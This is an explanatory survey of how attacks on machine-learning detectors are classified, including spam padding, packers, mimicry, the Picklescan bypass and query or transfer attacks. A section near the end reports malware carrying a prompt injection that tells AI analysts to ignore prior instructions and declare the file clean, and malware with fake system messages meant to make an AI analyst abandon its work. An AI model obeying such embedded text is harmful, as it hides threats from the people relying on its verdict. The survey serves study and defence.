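# Taxonomies of evasion and obfuscation attacks on machine-learning detectors

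## How a machine-learning detector works and where it can be fooled

A machine-learning detector is a program that scores each item it receives and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. The score comes from a model, a formula that a computer has fitted to past examples, usually ones that people had labelled malicious or benign. Email providers use detectors to catch spam and phishing, antivirus companies to catch malware, and network operators to catch intrusions. Other detectors flag machine-written text, forged faces, or hostile prompts to chatbots.

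Evasion means changing an item or a behaviour at the time of use so that a particular detector fails to flag it. People who send spam or malware, for example, change it until it gets through. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the earliest work on evasion to 1988 and the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks on AI. They also count more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, the study of such attacks, between 2021 and July 2024. Taxonomies sort the attacks into classes because there are too many to compare one by one. Spam is a good place to begin because the simplest spam filters only add up numbers.

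### From message to verdict

When an email arrives, the mail server passes a copy to the filter. Anything outside that copy, such as the web page behind a link, does not affect the result. A parser then splits the raw message into headers, subject and body, and the body into words.

The next step, feature extraction, turns words into numbers. In a simple filter, each feature stands for one word and is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if not. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They made a feature of every word in the subject or body, added some properties of the headers, and dropped anything that occurred fewer than ten times, which left just under 290,000 features. Researchers call these numbers the feature space, and the real messages, files or actions behind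 them the problem space. The attacker works in the problem space, but the model receives only the numbers, and much evasion exploits the imperfect match between the two.

The model then computes the score. In a linear filter every feature has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights of the features present. One of Lowd and Meek's two filters was a naive Bayes filter, in which the weight of a word is

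log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

the logarithm of how many times likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. With logarithms to base 2, a word four times as common in spam gets a weight of +2, and a word twice as common in legitimate mail gets −1. (The "naive" part is the assumption that words occur independently of one another, which is what allows the filter simply to add the weights.) The filter compares the sum with its threshold.

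The people who run the system decide what happens next. They may delete the message, put it in a junk folder, or pass it to a human. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends the cases it scores as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to get past the detector, mostly by crude means such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. The success of those 100 attacks depended on the analysts as well as the model.

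An attacker can interfere at any of these steps. Some attacks keep the revealing material out of the copy that is collected. Others target the parser. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) describes earlier work in which such attacks, using invisible characters and look-alike letters, badly impaired text models.

### Two alterations with the same result

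Suppose the filter flags any message that scores 3 or more. A message with two suspicious words worth 2 points each, and other words worth 0, scores 4, so the filter flags it. The sender can easily evade the filter in two ways.

| Message | Sum | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 + 2 | 4 | flagged |
| Two innocent words added, worth −1 each | 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 | 2 | passes |
| One suspicious word misspelled | 2 + 0 | 2 | passes |

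The two altered messages can't be told apart by score alone, but the changes take effect at different steps. The added words leave the suspicious ones in place and outweigh them when the filter computes the sum. The misspelling takes effect earlier, at feature extraction. The filter has no feature for the misspelled form, so the word adds nothing to the score, although a human reader still understands it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) calls the first change "good word insertion" and the second "bad word obfuscation".

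The difference between the two attacks matters when repairing the filter. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposes a model without negative weights, so adding words to a message can never lower its score. This rules out the first attack completely but does nothing about the second. The method in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) restores the misspelled word and its 2 points, but a message padded with correctly spelled innocent words would still get through. A defender who records only that two messages got past the filter has no basis for choosing between these remedies, which is the basic reason to classify attacks by mechanism as well as by outcome.

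*Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, reports the programmer Paul Graham's objection that one incriminating word weighs so much that a spammer would need a great many innocent ones to offset it. Lowd and Meek measured how many. Adding random dictionary words made the message look more like spam. With the most frequent words of ordinary English, the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 to get a typical blocked message through. With words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, the spammer needed 112 for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the other filter, using the best source of words for each. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter and see the results needed only about 30 words to get half of the blocked spam through.

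The evidence on misspelling is more mixed. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite one study in which obfuscating words had little effect on older statistical filters, and another in which small character changes cut a deep-learning model's accuracy on a spam dataset from 99% to 40%. Which mechanism is stronger therefore depends on how the filter turns text into features.

### Error rates and the threshold

Detectors make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious items that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. The classifier in *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark for malware classifiers, detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%. It therefore misses about 5.5% of malicious files and raises 10,000 false alarms for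 every million benign files, more than many operators would tolerate.

The evasion rate is the share of valid altered malicious items that a detector misses at a stated threshold. An altered item is valid if it still does its malicious job. Malware has to run, and spam has to make sense to its reader.

An evasion rate needs to be reported with the detector's threshold because the rate depends on it. In the spam example, both altered messages pass at a threshold of 3, so the evasion rate is 100%. At a threshold of 2, the filter catches both and the rate is zero. At a threshold of 5, the rate is 100% again, but the original message also passes, so the attacker gains nothing by altering it. Testing against a detector that flags very little can therefore produce a high evasion rate even if the attack is ineffective.

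Lowd and Meek observed this in practice. They set their filters to a false-positive rate of 10%, which they admit sounds excessive and attribute partly to users mislabelling their mail. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable to added words, as expected, because a lower false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, which leaves the scores of blocked spam closer to that threshold.

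Reporting the raw threshold is not enough either, because the same threshold can give very different false-positive rates on different detectors. *RAID* (2024), a benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, reports these rates for twelve detectors at several thresholds. At a threshold of 0.5, LLMDet had a false-positive rate of 96%, while that of Binoculars was almost zero. Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell from 47.3% to 1.70% as its threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.95. An evasion rate should therefore be reported with the false-positive rate, measured on the model under attack. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks this measurement. Its threshold should give a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that figure comes from a 2017 version of the data, and nobody rechecked it on the 2018 model that the study used. The study also does not test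 whether the altered files still work, so its results are not evasion rates in the sense above.

*MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing text detectors, sensibly fixes the threshold during calibration and uses it for both unaltered and altered items. Its main measure is the attack success rate, which has a different denominator from the evasion rate. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the share of items classified correctly before the attack that the detector misclassifies afterwards. If a spam filter misses 10 of 100 spam messages before they are altered and another 45 afterwards, the evasion rate is 55%, but the attack success rate is 50% (45 of 90). If a poor filter misses 50 of the 100 beforehand and only 5 more afterwards, the evasion rate is still 55%, but the attack success rate is 10% (5 of 50). Readers comparing figures across papers need to check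 which rate each paper reports and, ideally, the false-negative rate before the attack.

### Evasion, poisoning and adversarial examples

Both altered messages in the example are aimed at a filter that has already been trained. Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or changes training examples, or tampers with the training process, so that the model makes errors that suit the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated computer worm signatures, and the first against spam classification to 2008.

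The line between evasion and poisoning is clear in principle, but older writing on spam blurs it. The 2016 review of spam filtering uses "Bayesian poisoning" for padding spam with innocent words, which is evasion. It also describes how the padding can affect later filtering. If a user marks the padded message as spam and the filter retrains on it, the innocent words start to count as evidence of spam, and legitimate mail that contains them is more likely to be junked. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which a filter's false-positive rate rose after training on padded messages. A message that evades a filter can therefore also poison it once the message enters the training data, whether or not the sender intended this.

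Retraining can also work against the spammer. Lowd and Meek got their odd result for random dictionary words because so much spam already contained random words that each one had become slight evidence of spam.

The term *adversarial example* applies to evasion. Vassilev and colleagues define it as "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a deployed model, where a testing sample is any item the model processes after training. Both altered spam messages qualify. The definition does not require the change to be subtle, although changes in image research are often too small for a person to notice and many readers take that to be part of the meaning. A spam message with 112 appended words is therefore an adversarial example even though the change is easy to see.

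### What a taxonomy has to do

In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, Howard and Longstaff (1998) describe a taxonomy as a scheme that divides a body of knowledge into categories and states how the categories relate. They list six criteria for a good taxonomy. Its categories should not overlap, and together they should cover every case. Their definitions should be precise enough to make clear where each case belongs. A case should be classified the same way whoever does it and whenever they do it. The taxonomy should also be intuitive enough to be generally accepted, and it should give its users some insight into the field.

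Most schemes fail some of these criteria. Howard and Longstaff criticize the most common kind, a plain list of attack names, because the names overlap (a virus can contain a logic bomb) and because real attackers use several methods at once. The same problem arises when a spammer pads a message and also misspells a word in it. The obvious fix is to classify each change instead of the whole message, though one message may then get two labels. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (1996), Bishop and Bailey wanted a scheme as strict as a biologist's, in which every specimen has exactly one place. They showed that two security flaws could each go in more than one place under each of three existing classifications. Howard and Longstaff concede that a taxonomy is an approximation and will fail some of their criteria, which seems the more realistic standard for attacks on detectors.

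A catalogue of observed behaviour grows as reports come in, whereas a taxonomy can include a combination that is possible but that nobody has yet tried. ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour against computer networks that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, draws mainly on public reports of incidents. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) note in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the paper that sets out its design, that victims never make the vast majority of discovered incidents public and that ATT&CK is not an exhaustive list of attack routes. The absence of an attack from ATT&CK is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it. MITRE also calls ATT&CK a taxonomy, and it does sort its entries, but it fails the no-overlap test because one entry can serve several of an attacker's aims.

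Three terms from ATT&CK recur throughout the literature. A *tactic* is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, a *technique* is a general method of achieving it, and a *procedure* is a specific way of carrying out that method. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of stolen logins, where the tactic is to obtain credentials and the technique is to dump them from the operating system. The procedure is one attacker's use of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to get into a specific system process and read the credentials from its memory. In the spam case, the tactic would be to get past the filter, the technique to add innocent words, and the procedure one spammer's use of a specific word list. Lowd and Meek's own lists would not count as procedures, because MITRE uses the term only for what real attackers have done.

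A single procedure can span several techniques. MITRE counts three separate behaviours in its credentials example: using PowerShell, injecting code into another process, and reading that process's memory. An analyst who files the incident only under credential dumping describes it correctly but leaves out two behaviours that a detector might have caught.

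## Evasion, obfuscation, mimicry and impairment: four different things

Security writers often use "evasion" for anything that helps an attacker go unnoticed. That covers four different things, and a defence against one may not work against another.

*Evasion*, in the strict sense, depends on the detector and its threshold. A change to an item counts as evasion if the same detector, at the same threshold, flags the original but misses a valid altered version. Another detector may give the opposite result, so it makes little sense to call a file evasive without naming the detector it evades.

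*Obfuscation* rewrites a program, message or file so that it is harder to analyse but still does or means the same thing. It can be identified by comparing the rewritten version with the original, without a detector. A company that scrambles its own code to stop competitors copying it has obfuscated the code, even though it has nothing to evade.

*Mimicry* is a kind of evasion in which a malicious item gets through because it resembles the benign items the detector has learned. One can test for it by replacing the borrowed benign material with the same amount of neutral filler. If the item still gets through, the resemblance was not the reason. Lowd and Meek's spam experiments happen to include this comparison. Random dictionary words did not help the spammer, so padding a message with innocent words is mimicry. Misspelling a suspicious word is evasion by obfuscation.

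*Impairment* is an attack on the detector itself, or on people's trust in it. Analysts can test for it with a second malicious item that the attacker has not altered and that the detector used to catch. If the detector now misses that item, or raises an alarm that nobody acts on, the attack was impairment. After an ordinary evasion, the detector still catches the second item.

### How obfuscation works

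The standard classification of obfuscation comes from *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations* (Collberg, Thomborson and Low, 1997), which aimed to help small software companies protect their Java programs, not to evade detectors. Competitors can easily turn such programs back into readable source code. The paper defines an obfuscating transformation as one that turns a program P into a program P′ with the same observable behaviour. If P finishes normally, P′ must also finish and produce the same output. P′ may be slower, and may create files or send messages that P did not, provided the user does not experience these side effects. This allowance suits a Java developer better than a malware analyst, because the files and messages a user never notices are often the behaviour that matters to the analyst.

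The taxonomy sorts transformations mainly by the kind of information they target. Layout changes remove comments and formatting or scramble variable names. Data changes alter how a program stores its values, for example by splitting one variable into several. Control changes disguise the order in which a program carries out its steps, for example by merging unrelated procedures or inserting code that never runs. Preventive changes exploit weaknesses in the tools that analysts use to make code readable again. These come closest to evasion because some target a specific tool, but they are not evasion if the tool only translates code and gives no verdict.

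Collberg and colleagues judge each transformation by its potency, resilience and cost. Potency is how much harder the program becomes for a human to understand:

potency = E(P′) / E(P) − 1,

where E is a standard measure of complexity, such as the number of conditions that the program tests. If a program has four conditions and the obfuscator adds two, the potency is 6/4 − 1 = 0.5. By this measure a programmer could make any code potent by adding tests such as "if 5 equals 2", but a simple tool would recognize them as false and delete them. Resilience is how well a transformation holds up against such tools. It combines the effort of writing the tool with the time and memory that the tool needs. The scale runs from "trivial" to "one-way", which means that nobody can undo the change because the information is gone. Cost is the extra time and memory that the obfuscated program uses.

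A transformation that does well on one of the three measures often does poorly on another. Removing the formatting can't be undone and doesn't slow the program, but it barely confuses anyone. Scrambling names has the same two advantages and is much more potent, because readers learn a great deal from names. An obfuscator can also translate part of a program into code for an invented machine and include an interpreter to run it, but each level of interpretation usually makes that part about ten times slower.

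Many control changes rely on *opaque predicates*, conditions whose result the obfuscator knows but is hard for an analysis tool to determine. One example in the paper tests whether x²(x+1)² is divisible by 4. It always is, because either x or x+1 is even, and the square of an even number is divisible by 4. A tool that cannot establish this has to treat both outcomes as possible.

*Manufacturing Cheap, Resilient, and Stealthy Opaque Constructs* (1998), by the same authors, added a fourth criterion, stealth, which is how well obfuscated code blends in with the code around it. Stealth matters most for detection, because a program can be very hard to read but very easy to notice. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (2023) reports that researchers broadly accept the four criteria but have no agreed way to define or measure potency, resilience or stealth. Two analysts may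 therefore reasonably disagree about whether a program is "heavily obfuscated".

### Packed programs and the wrong lesson

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the original code when the program runs. Collberg and colleagues list encryption separately from obfuscation, but packing meets their formal definition of obfuscation, and later writers usually count it as such. Malware authors pack programs to hide the contents, while legitimate companies do it to protect their code and prevent unlicensed use.

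In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues used Themida, a commercial packer, to pack 613 ordinary programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10. They submitted the packed files to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, and more than ten products flagged 564 of them. The programs were harmless and packing them caused the alarms, so this is obfuscation without evasion.

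To find out why, the researchers trained their own detectors on static features, which are properties of a file that a computer can read without running it. They started with 50,724 Windows programs from 2017, of which 4,396 were benign and unpacked, 12,647 benign and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. They also packed these programs again with nine widely used packers and one they had written, so that they knew which packer had produced each resulting file.

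In one experiment, a detector trained on unpacked benign programs and packed malware did well on new programs of the same two kinds, wrongly flagging only 2.64% of the unpacked benign ones. But it wrongly flagged 23.40% of packed benign programs.

In a more telling experiment, the researchers trained the detector on benign programs packed with four packers and malicious programs packed with the other five, then swapped the packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the packers, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The detector had learned to recognize the packers, so it was usually wrong once they no longer matched the labels.

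This happens because packers leave recognizable traces, and training favours any feature that separates malicious examples from benign ones, whether or not it has anything to do with malice. A model that the researchers trained only to name the packer was right 99.99% of the time. If most of the packed programs in the training data are malicious, a detector can easily learn to treat "packed" as "malicious".

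The false-positive rate on packed programs fell from 99.76% to 16.03% as the share of packed programs among the benign training examples rose from none to all. Packing evidently leaves some useful information in the file. For example, most of the packers kept the headers of archives stored inside the original program, and these were far more common in benign programs. But these headers reveal little about what a program does, and the improvement did not always carry over to packers missing from the training data. When the researchers left one packer out, the false-positive rate on its files ranged from 5.16% to 83.06%, depending on the packer.

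Their own packer encrypted the whole program. A detector trained on the packed files still reached 72.67% accuracy, but only because benign programs in the collection tended to be larger, which affected the size and apparent randomness of the packed files. Without those two features, and with the remaining features selected again, accuracy was 50%.

Packing can also help malware get past detectors. A detector trained on the nine known packers missed 41.84% of the packed malware collected in the wild. This is a false-negative rate, not an evasion rate, because nobody checked whether the detector would have caught the same malware unpacked. The study also describes a clearer case, the malware family Zeus, which obfuscates its program by packing it and then evades simple tests for packing by adding chosen bytes that make its files look less random.

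### Mimicry and impersonation

Aghakhani and colleagues also attacked their detector directly. They took malware it had caught and inserted byte sequences that were more common in benign programs, without changing what the malware did. This produced versions that the detector no longer flagged. The paper describes a very similar attack on a commercial product from Cylance, in which another group copied text from an online game into malicious files. Both attacks left the malicious code in place and no harder to read, so they are mimicry without obfuscation.

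Attackers can also mimic a program's normal behaviour. In 2002 David Wagner and Paolo Soto analysed mimicry attacks on detectors that monitor running programs. These detectors record the system calls, or requests to the operating system, that a program makes in normal use, and raise an alarm when a short sequence of calls is new. Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker could mix the calls needed for an attack with harmless ones until every short sequence also occurred in normal use, so the detector would monitor every call without raising an alarm.

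Biometrics makes a related distinction in different terms. The standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 deals with people who present something to a sensor, such as a mask or a false fingerprint, to interfere with a recognition system. A *concealer* tries not to match their own record, while an *impostor* tries to match someone else's. A fugitive walking past a camera linked to a watch list is a concealer, and a burglar at a door with a face lock is an impostor.

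Concealment is evasion but doesn't have to be mimicry, since a face that matches nobody is enough. Impersonation is a more demanding form of mimicry than a spammer's, because an impostor has to resemble one particular person, while a spam message only has to look like legitimate mail in general. Changing the threshold to accept weaker matches makes concealment harder and impersonation easier, so a test result for one can't substitute for a test result for the other.

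### When the detector and its target read an item differently

Some evasions need neither obfuscation nor mimicry. A network intrusion detector watches packets and tries to predict what the receiving computer will do with them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) argued in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that the traffic alone does not contain enough information to predict this. The detector may accept a packet that the receiving computer rejects, or the reverse.

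They call the attack *insertion* when the detector accepts a packet that the destination rejects, and *evasion* when the detector rejects a packet that the destination accepts. Suppose a detector searches for the word "attack". With insertion, an extra packet might make it read "attxack" while the destination discards the x. With evasion, the detector might drop a packet and read "atack" while the destination receives the whole word. *IDS Evasion Part I* (2011), an introduction for new analysts, gives the example of a detector that doesn't verify checksums, which show whether a packet arrived intact, and so may accept damaged packets that the destination discards.

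Both attacks are evasion in the broader sense defined above, so readers of the older literature need to check which sense a writer is using. Ptacek and Newsham's remaining category, denial of service, disables the detector. Because the detector only watches the traffic, the network keeps running without it, a property that *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* calls "fail-open". Later attacks then don't need to be altered to get through, which makes denial of service a form of impairment.

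A recent case on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models, works much like the 1998 attacks. In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported that two models on the site contained malicious code. Both were stored in Pickle, a file format that can run commands when loaded. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, checks such files for dangerous functions but had not marked the models as unsafe.

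ReversingLabs traced the problem to a difference between the scanner, Picklescan, and the software that loads the models. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before scanning it, whereas the loader runs each command as it reads it. Both models had the malicious code at the beginning and a fault soon afterwards, so the loader would run the code before reaching the fault. To confirm this, the company made two harmless test files, one valid and one broken, that differed by one byte. Picklescan reported the dangerous function in the valid file but gave only an error for the broken one. The loader ran the commands in both.

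The test files are better evidence than the models themselves, because the models were also compressed in an unusual format, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason Picklescan missed them. The same compression prevented the standard loading function from opening the models, so it is doubtful that they would have worked against an ordinary user.

This is evasion in Ptacek and Newsham's sense. It is not obfuscation, because the malicious code was readable once analysts had unpacked the file. Impairment fits less well because the scanner would still catch the next valid malicious file, although it did fail on this one. Corrupting the file would have achieved nothing if the site had blocked every file that the scanner could not process.

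Two catalogues classify the case differently. *Corrupt AI Model*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the corruption as a way to evade a model scanner. *nullifAI*, an entry in a Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) catalogue, files the case under "Trust and Signing" because the attacker exploited people's trust in models on Hugging Face. The two classifications are compatible, since MITRE's covers how the file got past the scanner and CNCF's covers why somebody might load it. MITRE's entry is the useful one for repairing the scanner. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to identify threats in broken files.

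### Malware with a message for an AI analyst

Analysts increasingly use language models to examine suspicious programs, which gives malware authors a new target. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program, apparently a prototype, that somebody uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained plain-English text telling any AI model that read it to ignore its previous instructions and reply that it had detected no malware. This is a prompt injection, text that a model receives as material to analyse but may treat as an instruction. Check Point tried it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis.

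The passage is best described as attempted evasion. It was meant to produce a false verdict on one file, but it failed against the two models that Check Point tested. It does not obfuscate anything, and it would be odd to call it mimicry, since harmless programs do not normally contain text telling analysts what to conclude. The program's author did use obfuscation elsewhere, encrypting most of the program's text and adding opaque predicates, which Check Point found unimpressive.

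People can still disagree about the passage because an AI analyst is not always a detector. If the model gives a verdict and a system acts on it, the model works as a detector even without a numerical score. If it only explains code to a human, misleading it makes the program harder to understand, which is closer to the preventive obfuscation in Collberg and colleagues' taxonomy. PromptRiskDB's *Malware Prototype with Embedded Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on this case, divides the case into eight steps, so it can list Resource Development and Execution as aims alongside Defense Evasion.

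A newer example is harder to classify. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program that steals data from Apple computers. The program, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea, carries 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and failed operations. According to SentinelLABS, the messages are meant to make an AI analyst abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to do it. The attack can therefore succeed without the model calling the file harmless.

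Under the second-item test, if the AI analyst fails to examine this file but examines the next one normally, the attack is at most an evasion, and only if the system lets unexamined files through. If the messages also stop it from working on later files, the attacker has impaired it. SentinelLABS does not report a test of either outcome. It notes that conventional scanners on VirusTotal had not flagged the program, but this is not evidence that the messages work, because the messages target language models.

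### False alarms as an attack

Aghakhani and colleagues warn that false alarms on packed software can wear users down until they miss real threats. An attacker can try to cause this deliberately. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) considers a website that monitors posts with two models. A classifier sorts the posts, for instance into hate speech and acceptable speech, and an attack detector looks for signs that someone has altered a post to fool the classifier. A human moderator checks each post the detector flags.

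RedHerring adds words to a text so that the attack detector raises an alarm, while the classifier still gives the right answer and the meaning stays the same. The moderator sees a correctly classified post flagged for no apparent reason. Rusert tested the method on three attack detectors, using news articles and film reviews. Average accuracy fell by about 39 points for two of the detectors and 62 for the third. The classifiers' accuracy rose slightly, because the method rejects any word that would make them fail.

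Three people then judged whether texts were under attack. Their majority verdict agreed with the detector on 87% of unaltered texts, 67% of texts with an ordinary attack on the classifier, and 41% of the RedHerring texts. These results show that the people and the detector disagreed about individual texts, but the experiment did not test whether moderators would start ignoring alarms after a week of such posts.

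The method looks like evasion in reverse, since the attacker alters an item to push its score above the threshold instead of below it. It therefore makes sense to group it with evasion when studying how models fail. But its purpose is to discredit the detector, so under the definitions used here it is impairment. The altered post does not have to be malicious. Rusert's main example is hate speech that the classifier correctly recognizes, but in the system he describes the site may reject such a post before it reaches the attack detector, so harmless posts would seem to suit the attacker better.

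It is also debatable whether the alarms are false. Somebody altered the text with an attack algorithm, so a detector of altered text is right to flag it. Rusert counts the alarm as an error because the alteration did not fool the classifier and was not meant to. The answer depends on whether the detector is meant to find all altered text or only text altered to change the classifier's answer. Developers should decide this before they measure a false-positive rate.

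Retraining one of the detectors on RedHerring texts recovered only 5 to 9 points of accuracy. A simpler defence, which discounts an alarm when the classifier is very confident, worked much better. On the news articles, it raised one detector's accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%, but it lowered that detector's accuracy on ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 88.9%, making those attacks more likely to get through.

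## Classifying attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access

Evasion, obfuscation, mimicry and impairment differ in what happens to the item or the detector. Most academic taxonomies instead classify attacks by what the attacker wants, what they know about the model, and what they can do to it. Two spammers who send identical padded messages can therefore fall into different classes if one has a copy of the filter and the other has to guess how it works.

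### Influence, violation and specificity

Marco Barreno and colleagues published an influential early scheme in 2006 that sorts attacks along three axes. Ling Huang and colleagues extended it in 2011.

*Influence* separates causative attacks, which change the training data or training process and are also called poisoning, from exploratory attacks, which target a finished model. The term "exploratory" is a little misleading, because it also covers a spammer who sends one message and never probes the filter.

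*Violation* is the kind of harm an attack causes. In an integrity violation, malicious items pass as benign. In an availability violation, the detector makes so many errors, including false alarms, that it becomes unusable. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model, such as details about people in its training data.

*Specificity* is how narrowly the attacker chooses targets. A targeted attack concerns one item or a small set, such as a fake invoice that has to reach one accountant. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker is satisfied with success on any item.

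Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack. It can be targeted or indiscriminate, which affects how to interpret a test result. An evasion rate of 5% would be of little use to an attacker who needs to deliver one invoice, but it might be profitable for someone who sends a million messages. RedHerring, which floods moderators with alarms, is also exploratory, but it aims to violate availability.

However, the scheme can't distinguish between the two altered spam messages, because its axes describe the attacker's position and not how the attack works. Padding a message with innocent words and misspelling a suspicious word are both exploratory integrity attacks, usually indiscriminate, but they need different fixes.

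### What later taxonomies changed

Pitropakis, Panaousis and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Survey of Attacks Against Machine Learning*, argued that the 2011 scheme no longer covered newer attacks as well. They grouped the features of an attack into two phases, preparation and manifestation. Preparation covers what the attacker knows, what kind of algorithm they face, and whether they plan with game theory. Manifestation covers specificity, the choice between poisoning and evasion, and whether several attackers collude. They replaced the violation axis with the attack's effect on error rates (more false positives, more false negatives, or both), which someone running a detector can measure directly. Their scheme leaves out privacy attacks because the survey covers only poisoning and evasion.

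A month later NIST published a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), with three main branches: attacks, defences and consequences. Earlier writers had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. The draft separates the two because the outcome also depends on the defence and may not be what the attacker wanted. The malware that Check Point found, with its message to AI analysts, shows why this is sensible. Its author apparently intended an integrity violation, but the malware did not cause one in either of the models that Check Point tried.

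The draft describes evasion as solving an optimization problem to find a small change with a large effect. This description is too narrow because it fits image research much better than padded spam. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023, when it published the first draft of its successor.

The current version, by Vassilev and colleagues, first divides attacks by the type of system. Predictive AI, such as a spam filter, assigns classes or estimates numbers, while generative AI produces text, images or other content. The report then classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Consequences no longer have a separate branch, because the report defines goals by the system property the attacker wants to violate. Specificity is no longer an axis either, though some names, such as "targeted poisoning", still include it.

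Separating capabilities from knowledge is an improvement because an attacker can have either without the other. For example, an attacker may have read a full description of a model but be unable to submit anything to it. The report lists six capabilities for predictive systems. The two that matter most for evasion are query access, which is the ability to submit items and see the results, and control over the items that the model processes.

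For generative systems, the report adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. It also adds a capability called resource control, the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will read.

This division is awkward for detectors, because evasion appears in the index of attacks on predictive systems but not in the one for generative systems. Suppose a malicious file contains text meant to get it classified as harmless. The attack counts as evasion if a conventional classifier reads the file, but as indirect prompt injection if a language model reads it and follows the text as an instruction, even though the attacker, file and goal are the same. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that people use generative models for predictive tasks, but anyone who counts evasions by their index will miss those aimed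 at language models used as detectors. A hostile prompt that gets past a filter and then makes a chatbot break its rules belongs in both halves of the taxonomy, because it evades a predictive system and enables misuse of a generative one.

### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge as white-box, black-box or gray-box. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to query it. Gray-box attacks are everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues give examples such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its fitted weights, or one who knows which features the detector uses.

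Pitropakis and colleagues classify attackers' knowledge only by whether they know the ground truth and the learning algorithm. White-box attackers know both, black-box attackers know neither, and gray-box attackers know one "or" the other. The paper's formula uses the inclusive "or", so an attacker who knows both is gray-box as well as white-box. This is surely unintended, but it breaks Howard and Longstaff's rule against overlapping categories.

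The attacker's knowledge determines how they can find a change that evades the detector. The most direct method uses the *gradient*, a list of how fast the score would change as each feature changed. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, so a spammer who has it can look up the most useful words. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the attacker calculates the gradient, makes a small change that lowers the score, and calculates the gradient again. This requires the model itself or a good copy, and the attacker must still turn the new numbers into a real file or message.

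An attacker who doesn't have the model can still query the detector and, if it returns scores, estimate the gradient by experiment. For example, a spam message might score 4 against a threshold of 3. If adding a word lowers the score to 3.5, the spammer learns that the word is worth −0.5. Many such comparisons give roughly the information that a white-box attacker calculates directly.

Queries that return only a decision reveal much less. In the same example, the filter flags the message before and after the change, so the spammer learns only that the word didn't lower the score by more than 1 point. Attackers can get around this by working close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the decision. The Boundary Attack, an early method of this kind, starts with an altered item that already passes. It then takes random steps along the boundary between the two decisions, looking for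 a version closer to the original and rejecting any step that produces an item the model classifies correctly.

Vassilev and colleagues say that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes reports of success rates above 95% on image classifiers with that few queries, but finds the attacks less effective against commercial cloud services. It attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test the attacks.

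The remaining route is *transfer*. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradients to alter items so that it misclassifies them, and then tries the altered items on the real detector. The training labels can come from the real detector's outputs or from a separate dataset. Transfer works because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues mention that researchers used a substitute model to evade Proofpoint's email protection. Transfer also makes the distinction between black-box and white-box attacks less clear, because an attacker with only black-box access to the detector can build a substitute to which they have white-box access.

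### Evasion as a search for the cheapest change

Lowd and Meek gave query attacks a mathematical form in *Adversarial Learning*, another paper from 2005. The attacker has an ideal item x₀, such as the spam message they would send if there were no filter, and every departure from it has a cost. They look for

x* = the x that minimizes cost(x, x₀), among all x that the detector does not flag,

and may put only a limited number of queries to the detector. Lowd and Meek set the limit in general terms: the number of queries may grow as a polynomial in the number of features. This rules out trying every combination, because n words that can each be present or absent give 2ⁿ possible messages.

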